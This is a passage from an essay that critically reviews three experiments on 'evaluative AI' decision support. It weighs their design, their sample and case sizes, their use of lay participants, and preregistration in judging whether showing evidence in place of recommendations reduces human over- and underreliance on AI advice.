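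|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers | Three | Two | Two |
| Software narrows down the options | No | No | No |
| User chooses which evidence to open | Partly | In one group | Yes |
| Medium or high stakes | £2 bonus | Bonus of up to £6 | None reported |
| Infrequent decisions | 12 in about 18 minutes | 4, at about a minute each | 20 in about 35 minutes |

The biggest omission is probably the user's own hypothesis. Prudence begins by asking what you have in mind, but in all three experiments the researchers fixed the possible answers in advance. In the word puzzles, for example, participants judged whether a specific theme was present and did not have to propose one.

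Miller also lists features that none of these experiments included. The software could offer no input until the user picks an answer, and then respond only if its own assessment is strongly different. The user could select the facts they consider important and ask which hypotheses those facts support, or change a fact and see how the assessment changes. Miller wants the software to record which alternatives the user rejected and why, so that someone can reopen the decision later.

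Participants didn't use the software for long enough to become good at it. Miller cites Schulze and Hertwig's argument that people show fewer biases when they can practise a task, get feedback and look for information than when they make one-off judgements about a written description. If they are right, a half-hour session may underestimate how well people would eventually use either design.

Long use could also do harm that a short experiment can't detect. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance in a single case from a lasting dependence in which people lose the skill to decide for themselves. A design that keeps doctors practiced at making their own decisions might be worth having even if it didn't improve their immediate accuracy, but only a study lasting months could show that. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

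Defenders of the proposal can therefore say that a null result for a partial version doesn't refute the whole. Kornowicz takes a similar view of his own experiment, saying it tested one element of the framework. He suggests trying it with experts and with more than two possible answers, and thinks the framework still holds promise.

This is a fair reply, but if tests using two buttons and four incomes are too unlike Miller's design to count against it, then tests using three bar charts and 12 houses are also too unlike it to count in its favour.

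Proponents also can't give this reply every time. Any disappointing result could be due to lay participants, low stakes, a mediocre AI or people who didn't engage with the evidence, and Miller himself warned of the last of these. Proponents have to say which results would count against the proposal, preferably before anyone collects the data. Miller claimed that his design would reduce underreliance as well as overreliance. The house-price experiment counts against the claim about underreliance, since people with evidence rejected more good advice than people with a recommendation. Kornowicz also made a testable prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

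Supporters could make a similar commitment about the full design. For example, they could test specialists choosing among at least five diagnoses with help from an AI about as accurate as those hospitals use. One group would see the evidence, and another would see the same evidence plus a recommendation. If the first group did not outperform the second by a margin agreed in advance, hiding the recommendation would have failed where supporters expected it to work best.

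Researchers would also need to define which displays count as evaluative AI. Miller writes that it does not "(necessarily)" give recommendations, and he suggests, among other things, showing a probability for every option. He admits that this might make people fixate on the most likely one. A display with 80% beside one diagnosis and 10% beside each of two others is very hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

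### The people and the houses

The three experiments had 302, 375 and 290 participants, which is typical of the field; the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309. With participants divided among three or five groups, the experiments could detect a large effect, such as the drop in agreement with wrong predictions, but not the small differences in accuracy that might determine which design is better.

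More participants would not make up for having so few cases. The AI misjudged six houses, so each is worth 17 points of a participant's overreliance score. If everyone in the evidence group made the AI's mistake on house 9, as everyone in the follow-up study did, replacing it with a house on which nobody made the AI's mistake would have lowered that group's average by 17 points. Le and colleagues compared participants' average scores, so their p-values account for how the result might vary with different people, but not with different houses.

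All three experiments recruited members of the public through Prolific, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review also used novices. Miller had objected to earlier experiments on explanations because they mostly tested such people with little at stake, and the same objection applies to the experiments that support his proposal.

Two of the three papers have been peer reviewed. Kornowicz's appeared in a journal, and Le and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* is a short preprint from March 2026 that omits details a reviewer would probably ask for, such as the groups' average Brier scores.

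Miller and his co-authors conclude in favour of his idea in both the house-price paper and the word-puzzle paper. The one experiment without him found no benefit. With only three experiments, this could easily be a coincidence, since a single unfavourable result would come from the independent experiment one time in three by chance. If it isn't a coincidence, it still needn't involve dishonesty, because researchers who believe in a design may build a better version of it, or may choose a task, error rate and measure that happen to suit it.

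Le and colleagues published unfavourable results, including the rise in underreliance and their failed prediction that people would decide faster with evidence. But only Kornowicz reports registering his hypotheses before collecting data, a step that makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards. An independent team could repeat the house-price experiment fairly cheaply, with new houses and a group that gets no AI.
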